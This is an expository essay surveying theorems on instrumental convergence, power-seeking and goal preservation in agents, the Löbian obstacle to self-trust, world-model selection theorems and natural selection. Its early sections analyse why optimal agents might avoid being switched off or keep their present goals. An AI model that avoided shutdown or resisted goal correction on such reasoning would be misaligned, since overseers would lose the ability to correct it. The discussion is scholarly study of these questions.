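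In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad separates two claims in Bostrom's statement. The first is that having certain things would help an agent reach its goal, and the second is that the agent will therefore pursue them. The second doesn't follow from the first. A billion dollars would help most people get what they want, but few people try to become billionaires, because the attempt would take years and probably fail.

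*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) gave the convergence argument a mathematical form. It studied worlds with a finite number of states, in which a reward function gives each state a number and the agent follows the best possible policy. Suppose an agent at a fork can go left, where someone will switch it off forever, or right, into a hall that leads to three rooms. It can choose any room and stay there, and it cares only about its average reward over an endless future. There are 24 ways to assign the rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 to the three rooms and the switched-off state. The switched-off state gets the 4 in 6 of them, so the agent does best to go right in the other 18.

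The same count holds for any four different numbers. Turner and colleagues proved more generally that when the final outcomes on one side include a copy of those on the other, at least as many rearrangements of any reward function favour the larger side as the smaller. They defined the power of a state as roughly the best reward an agent can get from there, averaged over many reward functions. If each reward is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, being switched off has a power of 1/2 and the hall has a power of 3/4. By similar reasoning, most reward functions for the video game Pac-Man favour staying alive, although few of them resemble the game's real scoring.

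"Most" here refers to a count of rearrangements, which need not be equally likely. Turner and colleagues point out that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, so we shouldn't expect an arbitrary one. They assumed that the agent acts optimally and can see the full state of its world. They expected their main conclusions to extend to more realistic agents but did not prove it.

Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* makes different assumptions and reaches a more sceptical conclusion. He assigns a number to each complete way the world could go, including the agent's own actions, so the agent may care about how it reaches an outcome as well as the outcome itself. The numbers are unknown in advance and independent of one another. They all have the same expected value, and each is as likely to fall a given distance above it as below it.

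Under these assumptions, an agent facing a single choice between two acts is equally likely to prefer either, whatever the acts are. In the example of the fork, going right was best in three quarters of cases because the agent could pick its room later. If a lottery picked the room, an agent with randomly drawn desires would be as likely to go left as right.

Gallow does find a bias towards acts that leave the agent more choices later. He also finds a bias towards acts with more predictable results, if the values the agent assigns to outcomes follow the same bell curve, and a bias towards keeping its present desires in many situations. To illustrate the last bias, suppose an agent can keep its desires and then choose between A and B, or adopt new desires that will make it choose A. It will keep its desires if either of the two outcomes this leaves open is better than the one outcome of changing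 them. If the values of all three outcomes come from the same distribution, the chance of this is 2/3.

But he finds no general bias towards survival, resources or better thinking. A preference for having more choices can even lead an agent to risk its life. Suppose an agent can stop safely or play a round of Russian roulette, and faces the same choice again if it survives. With a limit of five rounds, it has six possible plans, five of which begin with pulling the trigger. If the agent were equally likely to adopt any plan, it would probably start by playing.

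Gallow's weakest assumption is that an agent's desires for different worlds are independent. An agent that would love a world with a million stamps would surely also like one with a million and one. If goals usually concern the amount of something, resources help achieve far more goals than they do in Gallow's model. Gallow has said that critics should direct their objections at his probability distribution over desires, and has asked which distribution they would use instead. Neither his distribution nor a count of rearrangements describes a process that actually produces agents, so we can't use either to tell how common any goal will be.

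Southan, Ward and Semler argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025) that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals, because an agent that drops a goal no longer has it and so isn't neglecting the means to it. Dropping a goal may not be irrational, then, but that doesn't make it likely. An agent that chooses by expected results will compare the results of keeping and dropping a goal while it still has that goal, so it will usually keep it.

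An agent would sometimes choose to replace its goals. A stamp collector that could otherwise expect only 1,000 stamps would agree to become a coin collector in exchange for 2,000 stamps. A smoker who wants to stop wanting cigarettes would take a pill that removed the craving.

### The Löbian obstacle

Even an agent that wants to pass on its goals unchanged may be unable to verify that its successor will pursue them. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this problem in 2013 for agents that take only actions they can prove are safe.

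Suppose such an agent uses a proof system T and wants to build a successor that follows the same rule. It can't check every action the successor will take, especially if the successor is cleverer. The agent knows only that the successor will have a proof in T that each action is safe. To conclude that the actions will be safe, the agent has to prove, in T, that whatever T proves safe is safe.

Löb's theorem, which Martin Löb proved in 1955, makes this impossible for any useful system. The theorem is that if T proves "if T proves S, then S", then T proves S. The proof uses a sentence L that means "if T proves L, then S".

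1. Suppose T proves L. T can also verify that it has proved L. Combining the two, T proves S.
2. T can carry out the reasoning in step 1, so T proves "if T proves L, then T proves S".
3. By assumption, T also proves "if T proves S, then S". Putting these together, T proves "if T proves L, then S", which is L.
4. Since T proves L, step 1 shows that T proves S.

Let S be the statement "it is safe to blow up the laboratory". If T could prove in general that its safety proofs are reliable, it would also prove S, and that every other action is safe.

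The agent can still trust a successor that uses a weaker system. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), by Bill Hibbard, describes a chain of such successors, in which each agent's system proves strictly less than its predecessor's. For example, we could add ten layers of axioms to ordinary arithmetic, each stating that the system below it is reliable. An agent with all ten layers could approve a successor with nine, which could approve one with eight, but after ten replacements the last agent could not approve any successor of this kind.

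In *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013), Nik Weaver suggests letting the second agent prove theorems but not act on them. This makes the problem easier, but a successor that can't act is a poor replacement.

*Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem* describes a toy program that avoids the obstacle by accepting a successor if it can prove that the successor won't fail any sooner than it would itself. It can accept an exact copy, because no program fails sooner than itself. But the argument that the whole chain of successors never fails assumes that the proof system is reliable, which the program can't prove.

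The difficulty also arises outside machines that search for proofs. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief, used in game theory, computer science and philosophy, become inconsistent when they allow sentences that refer to themselves. It proposes two replacements that avoid the inconsistency.

### What logical induction achieved

Löb's theorem concerns proof and doesn't carry over to reasoning with probabilities. *Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, describes a reasoner that gives probabilities to mathematical statements it hasn't yet proved or disproved, and revises them as it computes more. The reasoner must meet a requirement resembling that of a Dutch book argument, which is that no efficient betting program risking a limited sum can win an unlimited amount by betting at the reasoner's probabilities.

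A reasoner that meets this requirement comes to trust its own future beliefs. Roughly, it assigns a statement a probability of at least 95% given that it will later consider the statement more than 95% likely, even if it now thinks the statement is improbable. An agent subject to Löb's theorem can't prove the corresponding principle about its own proofs.

Self-reference still complicates a reasoner's trust in its future beliefs. Consider the sentence "my future self will give this sentence a probability below 0.5". If the future probability is exactly 0.5, the sentence is false, so a reasoner that assumes exactly 0.5 gives it a very low probability now and disagrees with its future self. A reasoner that assumes only that the future probability will be extremely close to 0.5 gives the sentence a probability of about 0.5 now. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017)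 therefore states the self-trust result for a reasoner that sees its future beliefs only with limited precision.

These guarantees cover only trust in beliefs, and an agent can trust what its successor will believe without trusting what it will do. A causal agent may be sure that it will judge the contents of the boxes correctly on Wednesday and still want to change which boxes it will take. The guarantees also hold only in the long run, with no useful limit on how long that is, and the known algorithm is far too slow to use. They also don't cover a successor that reasons from different information or has a different design. One of Demski's current research problems is when one such reasoner should trust another.

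### Which agents would rewrite themselves

To replace its goals or decision rule, an agent must be able to change itself, foresee the effects of the change, and be disposed to act on what it foresees. A bacterium can do none of this, so it can keep an unstable decision rule unless natural selection eliminates it. People can do it in part. They make promises, sign contracts and try to break habits, but can't simply edit their desires.

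Agents can also rewrite themselves without proving that the change is safe. Wang, Piękos and colleagues, in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, discuss AI coding agents that edit their own code and keep the versions that score well on programming tests. This process requires no proof, so the Löbian obstacle doesn't stop it. But it can still go wrong, because the versions that score best don't always lead to the best later versions.

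An agent can also easily be stable without being sensible. One with an overriding aversion to changing itself will keep its decision rule even if the driver leaves it in the desert as a result. Among agents that do revise themselves, encounters with good predictors would tend to remove some decision rules but far fewer goals. An agent that wants stamps and an agent that wants coins can both pay the driver, take one box and refuse to be rewired, and neither has any reason to adopt the other's goal.

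## What an agent must know in order to perform well

A stamp collector and a coin collector want different things, but both need to know where the shops are and how to get there. Agents that perform well may therefore differ less in what they know than in what they want. In 2021 Wentworth proposed looking for selection theorems, which are theorems about the internal features agents will have if something selects them for performance in a broad class of environments. He wanted to find out what form an agent's goals and world model take. A world model is information inside an agent that suffices to predict what its actions will lead to. Theorists usually assume a form in advance, for example by giving the agent a utility function, but Wentworth hoped to derive it from whatever does the selecting, such as natural selection, machine training or the market.

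He counted money-pump and Dutch book arguments as early selection theorems. The theorems about world models are a better test of the idea, because some of them assume very little about an agent except how well it performs.

### Good regulators

In the 1950s the psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby, a founder of cybernetics (the study of control in machines and living things), formulated the law of requisite variety, which concerns how many responses an agent needs to keep its situation under control. Suppose an opponent sets the hour hand of a clock to any of the twelve hours, and a regulator may move it forward by 0, 4 or 8 hours. The regulator can always bring the hand to 12, 1, 2 or 3. It can't narrow the range further, because three responses can bring at most three of the twelve positions to the same hour. In general, if different disturbances (here, the opponent's settings) always lead to different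 outcomes under the same response, the number of outcomes is at least the number of disturbances divided by the number of responses.

A regulator also needs to know which disturbance has occurred. If it could move the hand by any number of hours but could see only which half of the dial the hand was on, six outcomes would still be possible. In 2000, Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd proved that, in general, each bit of information about a system lets a controller remove at most one more bit of uncertainty than it could have removed blindly.

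Neither result requires much of an agent when one response suits every disturbance. This exception undermines a more famous theorem, which Roger Conant and Ashby published in 1970 in *Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system*. Their regulator sees the state of a system and responds to it, and the state and response together determine the outcome. They called a regulator good if it made the outcome as predictable as possible, measured by entropy. They proved that the simplest good regulator always responds the same way to the same state.

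Conant and Ashby's "Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System" proves much less than its title suggests. Suppose the goal is to keep a lamp green, and a reset button turns it green from any state. The best regulator presses the button every time. Its response to each state is fixed, so by Conant and Ashby's definition it is a model of the lamp, although an agent could follow this rule without knowing anything about the lamp's state. Their standard of goodness is also odd, because it measures only how predictable the outcome is. A heater that keeps a bedroom at exactly 60 degrees counts as a perfect regulator even if the person sleeping there wants it warmer.

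Wentworth repaired the theorem in 2021 by changing its assumptions about the regulator. His regulator tries to get good outcomes, not just predictable ones. It sees only some evidence about the state, and it must store what it has learned in memory before it finds out which task it will face.

For example, suppose a shepherd can work out from the evening clouds that the chance of rain tomorrow is 30%, 60% or 80%. If he only has to decide whether to take a coat, and a coat is worth carrying when the chance of rain is above 50%, he needs to remember only "coat" or "no coat". If he might also have to decide whether to move his flock uphill, which is worth the effort only above 70%, he has to remember which of the three chances it was. Wentworth showed that if the possible tasks are varied enough, the best regulator's memory must determine the whole probability distribution over states, given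 the evidence. That is a world model in a much stronger sense than Conant and Ashby's. But the proof covers only perfect performance, and it assumes that the regulator has a separate memory.

### Reading a world model from an agent's choices

In 2024, Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt dropped the requirement that the agent be perfect. They showed that any agent that keeps performing well when its environment changes must have learned an approximate model of what causes what. For example, a sailor whose barometer always works can head for port whenever the needle falls, but if other people might move the needle, the sailor also has to know that the needle doesn't cause the storm.

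*General agents need world models* (Richens, Everitt and Abel, 2025) then considered changing goals instead of changing environments. Its latest revision, *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025), has a more accurate title, since the theorem concerns information that an agent's policy contains and doesn't show that the agent needs to consult it.

The theorem makes these assumptions:

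- The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent has at least two actions. Taking action a in state s leads to state s′ with a fixed probability P, and the agent can get from any state to any other.
- The agent always sees which state it is in, and it doesn't choose at random.
- The agent accepts goals. A goal can be a state to reach, a sequence of such subgoals, or a choice between sequences. Its depth n is the number of subgoals in the longest sequence.
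- The agent is competent. If the best policy would achieve a goal with probability q, the agent achieves it with probability at least (1 − δ)q, for every goal up to depth n. Here δ measures regret, which is how far an agent's performance falls short of the best achievable.

Richens and colleagues assume nothing about how the agent works inside or whether its preferences are consistent.

The proof works by offering the agent choices between incompatible goals. Suppose a robot can try to climb a wet ramp, and each attempt succeeds with probability P. Its goal is to do one of two things:

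- press a red button, then try the ramp ten times and succeed at most r times
- press a blue button, then try the ramp ten times and succeed more than r times.

After the robot presses a button, the number of successful attempts is left to chance, so it should press the button for the likelier result. If P is 0.3, the chance of at most two successes is 38% and the chance of at most three is 65%. A perfect robot will therefore press blue when r is 2 and red when r is 3. Anyone who sees it switch at that point can infer that P is between about 0.26 and 0.36, without watching the robot on the ramp. More attempts give a narrower range, and similar choices about every other state and action reveal the rest of the transition probabilities. An imperfect robot may press the wrong button when the two chances are close, which makes the switch less informative.

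If P̂ is the estimate that an observer obtains in this way, then

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For P = 0.5 and an agent that handles goals of depth 101 perfectly, the error is at most √(0.5/100), or about 0.07. If the agent achieves its goals only half as often as the best policy would (δ = 0.5), the limit rises only to 0.1. Greater depth can offset much worse performance. An agent with δ = 0.99 would still have to contain probabilities accurate to within 0.1 if it maintained that standard on goals of depth 5,001.

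The bound is looser, relative to P, for rare events. If P is 0.01, the error at depth 101 can be as large as 0.014, which is more than P. So the theorem doesn't guarantee that an agent knows the event can happen, even if the agent is perfect at this depth.

Richens and colleagues tried a simplified version of the method in a randomly generated world with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on records of random behaviour, repeating the training ten times with different records of the same length. Agents with more data could handle deeper goals. But at every depth they failed completely at some goals, so they didn't meet the theorem's condition and its bound didn't apply to them. The average error of the recovered probabilities still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n was the greatest depth at which the agents' average regret was no more than 0.04, so agents that could handle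 goals four times as deep had about half the error. This result comes from only one small artificial world, but it suggests that an agent doesn't have to be competent at everything for its choices to reveal a good model.

An agent that cares only about the next step does not need such a model. Richens and colleagues proved that even if an agent is optimal at every goal it must achieve in its next step, its policy does not narrow down the value of any single transition probability. The agent has to know which action is best, but not how likely that action is to succeed. If pushing a door is more likely to open it than pulling, the agent should push, whether the chances are 90% and 20% or 3% and 1%.

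The two theorems together help with an old dispute in robotics. In 1991 Rodney Brooks argued that intelligent behaviour needs no internal representations, because "the world is its own best model". He had built robots that moved around rooms by reacting directly to what their sensors detected. Brooks could be right about a robot that only has to avoid the next obstacle, since it is close to the short-sighted agent. But his claim fails for an agent that succeeds at long sequences of subgoals, whatever they are, because its policy contains a model even if nobody put one there.

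### Random choices and hidden states

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended the theorem to agents that act at random and agents that can't see everything. An agent that knows nothing about the ramp can toss a coin to choose between the red and blue buttons, and it will still succeed at least half as often as the best agent. The extended theorem therefore requires δ to be below 1/2.

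Cifuentes also showed that a smaller and simpler set of goals is enough for agents that don't choose at random. Suppose the robot must commit in advance to either succeeding at its first attempt on the ramp or failing at each of its first s attempts. The chances are P and (1 − P)ˢ. If the robot prefers aiming for seven failures to aiming for one success, but prefers aiming for one success to aiming for eight failures, P must be between about 0.188 and 0.204. As the goals become deeper, the error of these estimates shrinks roughly as (log n)/n, which is faster than 1/√n.

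The result about hidden states is strange because the agent's choices must reveal the transition probabilities even if every state looks the same to it. This happens because the goals concern the actual states. An agent that moves at random will eventually pass through all of them, so it can achieve a goal without knowing it has done so, and it needs knowledge only to choose its first action. Cifuentes points out that an agent whose goals concerned its own observations could be optimal without knowing the underlying world. A penalty for slowness might also make the theorem false. Real agents mostly have to recognise success, and they can't wander forever, so this extension covers fewer of them than its title suggests.

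### How much a single goal requires

An agent with only one goal can know far less. In *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) considered an agent that maximises a single reward function in a world with n states and m actions. They found that an observer who started out knowing nothing about the transition probabilities would learn exactly n log₂ m bits about them from being told the best policy. For a world with 10 states and 4 actions, this is 10 × 2 = 20 bits.

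The proof relies on symmetry. A policy here is a choice of one action for each state, so there are mⁿ policies. Swapping the effects of some of the actions turns a world in which one policy is best into a world in which another is best. Each policy is therefore best in an equal share of the possible worlds. (Ties occur, but they are too rare to affect the calculation.) Learning the best policy leaves only one in every mⁿ possible worlds, or about one in a million in the example.

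Twenty bits is very little information about this world. The world has 10 × 4 × 9 = 360 independent transition probabilities, so the best policy carries on average one bit for every 18 of them. The agents that Richens and colleagues studied, by contrast, must contain an estimate of each one. Writing down the policy also takes exactly twenty bits of memory, two per state, so the agent could be a table with ten entries that makes no predictions.

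The result holds for any reward function that doesn't give every state the same reward, whether the agent adds up its rewards over a fixed period, discounts later ones or takes a long-run average. But the policy must be exactly optimal, and the observer's initial beliefs must treat all the actions alike. Harwood and colleagues make no claim about how an agent stores the information.

What an agent must know depends heavily on the range of goals it has to achieve. A specialist needs a few facts about what to do, while a generalist that makes long plans needs something close to a full description of its world.

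### Average performance and memory

Most agents do badly at something. An animal that finds food well may be hopeless at finding its way home in fog, so a theorem that requires good performance on every goal would not apply to it. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) assumes only a bound on average regret over a range of tasks. Its results also cover agents that choose at random and agents that can't observe their whole environment.

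Nayebi's tasks are bets. Each one specifies a series of actions and something that might be observed afterwards, and the agent bets on whether the observation will occur. The margin of a bet, m, is the distance of the event's probability from 1/2. Suppose the agent makes the wrong bet with probability w. The right bet wins with probability 1/2 + m and the wrong one with probability 1/2 − m, so the agent wins less often than it could by 2mw. Dividing this by the best achievable chance of winning gives the regret:

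δ = w × 4m / (1 + 2m).

For a margin of 0.25, where the right bet wins three times out of four, the fraction is 1/1.5, or about 0.667. If the average regret is 0.02, wrong bets with at least this margin make up at most 0.02/0.667 = 3% of the total probability. That 3% is a share of all bets, including those that are nearly coin tosses, so if only half of the bets have a margin of 0.25 or more, the agent could get up to 6% of that half wrong.

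So an agent with low average regret must be able to tell likely events from unlikely ones, but it doesn't have to know how likely they are. Nayebi constructed two worlds, each with four hidden states, where the best bets are always the same but some probabilities differ. To recover the probabilities, we have to offer the agent a choice between betting on the event and taking a lottery ticket with a known chance of winning, and vary that chance. Each chance sets a different threshold, as the shepherd's decisions did. With ten evenly spaced lotteries and no regret, the typical error of the recovered probabilities is at most 0.05. With an average regret of 0.02, that bound rises to about 0.21, which is too loose to be much use.

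An agent needs memory when situations that look the same require different bets. Suppose a rat sees a red or a green light, runs down a corridor, and reaches a fork that always looks the same. After a red light the food is on the left three times out of four, and after a green light it is on the right three times out of four. If both lights are equally common, a rat that forgets the light finds food half the time, while a rat that remembers it can find food three quarters of the time. The forgetful rat's regret is therefore 1 − 0.5/0.75, or one third. Nayebi proved more generally that an agent incurs regret whenever it confuses two histories after which opposite bets are better by a wide margin. An agent with low enough regret therefore can't confuse many such histories.

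The same reasoning applies to lasting conditions. If a clearing is a good place to feed except when a hawk is hunting nearby, an animal that feeds there has to keep track of whether a hawk is around, even when it sees no sign of one. Nayebi compares such internal variables, which affect many decisions at once, to hunger and emotion. He means that they play a similar role, and makes no claim about whether the agent feels anything.

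He also found conditions under which two agents must remember the same things. Both must have regret close to zero on the same tests, and neither may remember more than those tests require. Their memory states then correspond one to one, so that a simple relabelling turns one memory into the other. One rat might store the light as "red" or "green" and another as "left" or "right", but each must have exactly two states for it. (Researchers have measured similarities of this kind between trained neural networks, and Nayebi suggests that shared demands could explain them.)

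The ban on remembering anything extra is a strong condition. Low regret alone doesn't ensure it, since a rat that also remembers the smell of the corridor performs just as well at the fork. Some other pressure, such as the extra energy a larger brain uses, would have to remove the surplus. Without that pressure, the theorem guarantees only that the two memories share the distinctions that matter for the bets.

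### Are competent agents made of modules?

Nayebi's theorems also cover tasks that fall into separate groups, such as finding food and recognising relatives. An agent with low regret overall has to keep the distinctions that each group requires, which he calls informational modularity. The guarantee is weaker for groups that rarely come up. With a margin of 0.25 and an average regret of 0.002, an agent can miss the relevant distinctions at most 6% of the time in a group that makes up a tenth of the tests, but up to 60% of the time in one that makes up a hundredth.

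An agent can be modular in this sense without having separate parts. A single tangled memory could hold the information for both groups, just as one number from 1 to 12 can record both a choice among three things and a choice among four.

Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon had produced modules in the more literal sense in *Spontaneous evolution of modularity and network motifs* (2005). They evolved simulated electronic circuits by mutation and selection. One task was to detect when X differed from Y and Z also differed from W. When the task stayed the same, evolution found circuits that worked but whose connections were tangled. Kashtan and Alon then switched every 20 generations between this task and a similar one, detecting when X differed from Y or Z differed from W. The circuits then evolved a separate module for each comparison. When the task changed, they could adapt within a few generations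 by altering only the part that combined the two answers.

The tangled circuits did their task perfectly well, so good performance at a fixed task doesn't require separate modules. Modules had an advantage when the environment changed and the old and new tasks shared components. Jeff Clune, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Hod Lipson found in 2013 that modules also evolve for a fixed task if selection penalises each connection. A biologist who finds modules in an animal therefore can't conclude that its tasks required them, because a shortage of space or energy for wiring could also have produced them.

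### What good performance leaves open

As Nayebi stresses, no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must represent something its tasks never test. If an animal's food, mates and enemies never differ from their surroundings in ultraviolet light, it can perform perfectly without seeing ultraviolet. This is why two competent agents can represent the same forest very differently.

An agent can know the exact probability of every result of its actions and still not know what would have happened if it had acted differently. Suppose a drug cures half of the patients who take it, and a sugar pill also cures half. The two treatments might help the same people or entirely different people, so an agent that knows both cure rates may not know whether a patient who recovered after taking the drug would have recovered with the sugar pill. Nayebi shows that the probabilities of each action's results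 don't, in general, settle such questions, so an agent can be competent at the tasks he studies without knowing the answers.

Containing a model may involve very little, as the world with 20 states and 5 actions shows. By Nayebi's count, the proof by Richens and colleagues needs on the order of n × 5 × 20² test goals, or about 100,000 when the depth n is 50. An agent could store the right first move for each of these goals in a table of about 12 kilobytes. A second table, with 400 entries, could list which way to go from each state to reach any other. This agent would pass every test, and an observer could recover the transition probabilities from its choices, even though the agent never predicts anything.

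Tables work only when the list of goals is short. Cifuentes notes that the number of goals of depth n grows doubly exponentially with n, so no agent could store an answer for each. A complete set of transition probabilities for the same world takes only 20 × 5 × 19 = 1,900 numbers, whatever the goals are. An agent with limited memory that has to handle any deep goal will probably need something more like a model it can consult. This conclusion depends on limits on memory as well as on performance, and it doesn't rule out other ways of compressing the answers, such as rules of thumb that are nearly always right.

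Observers can also make the opposite mistake of concluding that an agent has no model because it performs badly. Richens and colleagues point out that an agent may know its world well and still plan badly, so its choices reveal less than it knows. Researchers who can look inside the agent may find the rest of that knowledge.

These theorems don't narrow down what agents want. A stamp collector and a coin collector can use the same road map, and an agent that can achieve any goal we give it could itself have any goal. The pressure towards accurate world models is convergent, since it acts on agents with very different designs and aims. But it acts only where something rewards competence at many tasks over many steps.

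Richens and colleagues suggest that animals may have faced such conditions. An animal that would die if it failed a new task needs low regret from the start. The demands of simple tasks might then explain why planning and imagination evolved, without any special cause such as a complicated social life. But natural selection favors animals that do better than their rivals, even if they fall short of the best possible policy. A species with high regret, and therefore perhaps a poor model of its world, can survive as long as nothing better competes with it.

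## How natural selection restricts which agents arise

Natural selection acts only on agents that already exist, and it can't favor a change because it will be useful later. It has still produced everything from bacteria to crows, but many workable designs can't evolve this way.

Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, examines the usual conditions for the process. The best-known list, by the biologist Richard Lewontin, has three:

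- Variation: the members of a population differ from one another.
- Heredity: offspring resemble their parents more than they resemble unrelated individuals.
- Differences in fitness: different kinds of individual leave different numbers of offspring.

Nothing here requires genes, or even life, so a population of computer programs or customs could also meet the conditions.

### The Price equation

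In the early 1970s George Price, a chemist who had turned to evolutionary theory, published an equation that splits any change in a population's average into two parts:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(wΔz).

Here z is an individual's value for some trait, and z̄ is the population's average. An individual's fitness, w, is its number of offspring divided by the population's average number. Δz is the average trait value of an individual's offspring minus the individual's own value. The first term is the covariance of fitness with the trait, which is positive when individuals with more of the trait tend to leave more offspring. *Price's equation made clear* (Gardner, 2020) calls this the selection term and the second one the transmission term.

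Suppose half the birds in a flock of 100 are wary and half are bold. Assume for simplicity that each chick has one parent and that all the parents die after breeding.

| | Wary | Bold |
|---|---|---|
| z | 1 | 0 |
| Parents | 50 | 50 |
| Chicks per parent | 3 | 1 |
| w | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Wary share of chicks | 90% | 0% |
| Δz | −0.1 | 0 |

The selection term is the average of wz minus the product of the averages of w and z, which is 0.75 − 0.5 = 0.25. The transmission term is half of 1.5 × (−0.1), or −0.075. The two terms add up to 0.175, so the wary share rises from 50% to 67.5%. Counting the chicks directly gives the same share, since 135 of the 200 are wary.

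If a third of wary parents' chicks are bold, however, the transmission term becomes −0.25 and the wary share stays at 50% in every generation. This happens even though all three of Lewontin's conditions still hold and wary birds still leave three times as many chicks. Godfrey-Smith discusses a similar example by the philosopher Robert Brandon.

The equation follows from the definitions of its terms, so it is true of any population, but it can't be used to predict anything until someone supplies values for those terms. Some critics have compared it to a footballer's explanation that his team will win by scoring more goals than the other side. Gardner replies that a child learning the game needs to know exactly this, and that we similarly learn from the equation what selection is.

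However, we can't tell from a covariance alone what caused it. If wary birds also happen to have darker feathers, dark feathers will spread too, even if they make no difference to survival. A feature can therefore be common among living agents without ever having helped them. Gardner removes the effects of luck by using each individual's expected number of offspring, but that number would be higher for dark birds as well. Godfrey-Smith counts a change in a trait as natural selection only if differences in that trait helped cause the differences in reproduction.

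He also replaces the number of offspring with the rate of reproduction. Suppose one kind of bacterium splits in two every day and another every two days. Each cell has two offspring, but after ten days one cell of the first kind has become 1,024 and one of the second kind has become 32.

In sexual species, the fittest kind may also be unable to breed true. Suppose medium height is best, and an animal is medium only if it inherits a "tall" version of a gene from one parent and a "short" version from the other. Even if only medium animals breed, on average half of their offspring will be medium, a quarter tall and a quarter short. Selection therefore can't produce a population in which every animal is the best height.

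### Godfrey-Smith's five dimensions

In his 2009 book *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, Godfrey-Smith placed populations in a space with at least five dimensions, rather than treating selection as something a population either undergoes or doesn't. O'Connor (2012) sets out these dimensions in her review, *Peter Godfrey-Smith, Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*.

| Property | What it measures | What happens when it is low |
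|---|---|---|
| H | how faithfully offspring inherit traits | improvements disappear as fast as they arise |
| V | how much individuals vary | selection has little to act on |
| α | how far one individual's reproductive success comes at the expense of others | a successful type need not displace its rivals |
| C | how far small changes in an organism make only small changes to its fitness | populations get stuck on poor designs |
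| S | how far reproductive success depends on an organism's own features | change is mostly luck |

Lightning strikes, for example, lower S because they kill birds regardless of their traits. If lightning alone determined which birds bred, the survivors would on average be no better at anything than the birds that died.

A complex adaptation such as an eye needs many improvements, and each must last long enough for the next to build on it. This is why only part of the space produces complex adaptations. Suppose a design has 20 parts, each of which can be right or wrong. Selection can establish the correct parts one at a time if each helps a little, but if only the complete set helps, a lineage has to find one combination out of about a million by chance. Heredity can also be too faithful, because perfect copying would never produce anything new.

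The cells in an animal's body are a marginal case. They vary, divide and pass on their genes, as their free-living ancestors did. But a liver cell's descendants all die with the animal, however vigorous the cell is, because only eggs and sperm give rise to new bodies. A cell's chance of leaving lasting descendants depends on where it is in the body, so S is low. The cells also compete much less than their ancestors did. Godfrey-Smith calls this shift de-Darwinizing, and it helps explain how many agents can become one. An animal that starts life as a single cell has cells with nearly identical genes, and setting aside a few of them for reproduction leaves the rest with little to gain by competing.

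In cancer, a cell's success again depends partly on its own features, because a cell with a mutation that makes it divide faster leaves more descendants than its neighbours. The lineage usually dies with the patient, which leaves little time for complex adaptations to evolve. A few cancers have escaped this limit, including a tumour that has passed from dog to dog for thousands of years.

Cultures occupy a large part of the space. A sacred text that scribes check letter by letter has high H, while a rumour has low H. People also combine ideas from many sources, which makes an idea's parents hard to identify. Godfrey-Smith adds that in culture the offspring may systematically differ from the parents. If strict parents always raised lax children and lax parents strict ones, larger families among the strict would mean more lax people in the next generation. The population would respond to selection,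 but the changes would not accumulate over generations.

O'Connor's main worry is that a single number can't capture these properties. One population might have a moderately smooth relation between form and fitness everywhere. In another, half of the possible changes might make no difference to fitness, while the other half have very unpredictable effects. The two populations could have the same average C but evolve very differently. Godfrey-Smith answers that scores of "high" and "low" may be the best we can do, and that he intends the space as an aid to thought. Such scores are enough to identify why selection is weak in a given population, but not to calculate what selection will produce.

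### Copying errors

Something more precise is possible for H. In 1971 the chemist Manfred Eigen calculated how much copying error a population can tolerate. Suppose the fittest type reproduces σ times as fast as every other type and has a genome of L sites, and copying changes each site with probability u. A copy has no errors with probability (1 − u)^L, which is about e^(−uL) when u is small. The fittest type can hold its own only if σe^(−uL) is greater than 1, so

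L < ln(σ) / u.

If σ is 10 and u is 0.0001, the limit is about 23,000 sites. Beyond this error threshold, the fittest type disappears among its own faulty copies. Raising the advantage σ from 10 to 1,000 only triples the limit, while copying ten times as accurately multiplies it by ten.

The threshold creates a problem for theories of the origin of life. According to *Local Neutral Networks Help Maintain Inaccurately Replicating Ribozymes*, an error rate of 1% is optimistic for early copying, and it limits a molecule to about 100 sites. This could encode a protein of only 33 amino acids, which could hardly do much. Accurate copying needs elaborate enzymes, and the genes for those enzymes wouldn't fit within the limit. Eigen and Peter Schuster suggested that several molecules short enough to fit the limit might have formed a ring, each helping to copy the next. RNA may also have reduced the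 problem, because it can both store information and act as an enzyme.

Modern organisms differ in how close they are to the error threshold. *Hypercycle* states that any organism's genome size is roughly one divided by its error rate per site. This rule works fairly well for viruses with RNA genomes, but *E. coli* miscopies only about one site in five billion, and its genome is about a thousand times shorter than the rule predicts. In organisms with proofreading enzymes, something other than the error threshold limits genome size.

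Eigen's formula assumes that all the other types are equally fit, that further errors never restore the fittest type, and that the population is extremely large. If the first assumption were relaxed so that half of all mutations were harmless, the limit in the example would double to about 46,000. *Phenotypic error threshold; additivity and epistasis in RNA evolution* gives the general formula and finds that plausible amounts of harmless mutation raise the limit only modestly.

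*Quasispecies Made Simple* (Bull, Meyers and Lachmann, 2005) shows that crossing the error threshold is different from dying out. Suppose type A leaves three offspring per parent and type B leaves two, but mutation spoils twice as large a share of A's offspring as of B's.

| Spoiled offspring (A, B) | Good copies per A parent | Good copies per B parent |
|---|---|---|
| 20%, 10% | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| 60%, 30% | 1.2 | 1.4 |

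In the second row, B replaces A even though A has more offspring. Both types leave more than one good copy, so the population keeps growing. When copying is poor, selection favours designs that tolerate mistakes over designs that work better but break easily. Bull and colleagues also found that if errors occasionally turn B back into A, A never quite vanishes, but the result is almost the same when these errors are rare.

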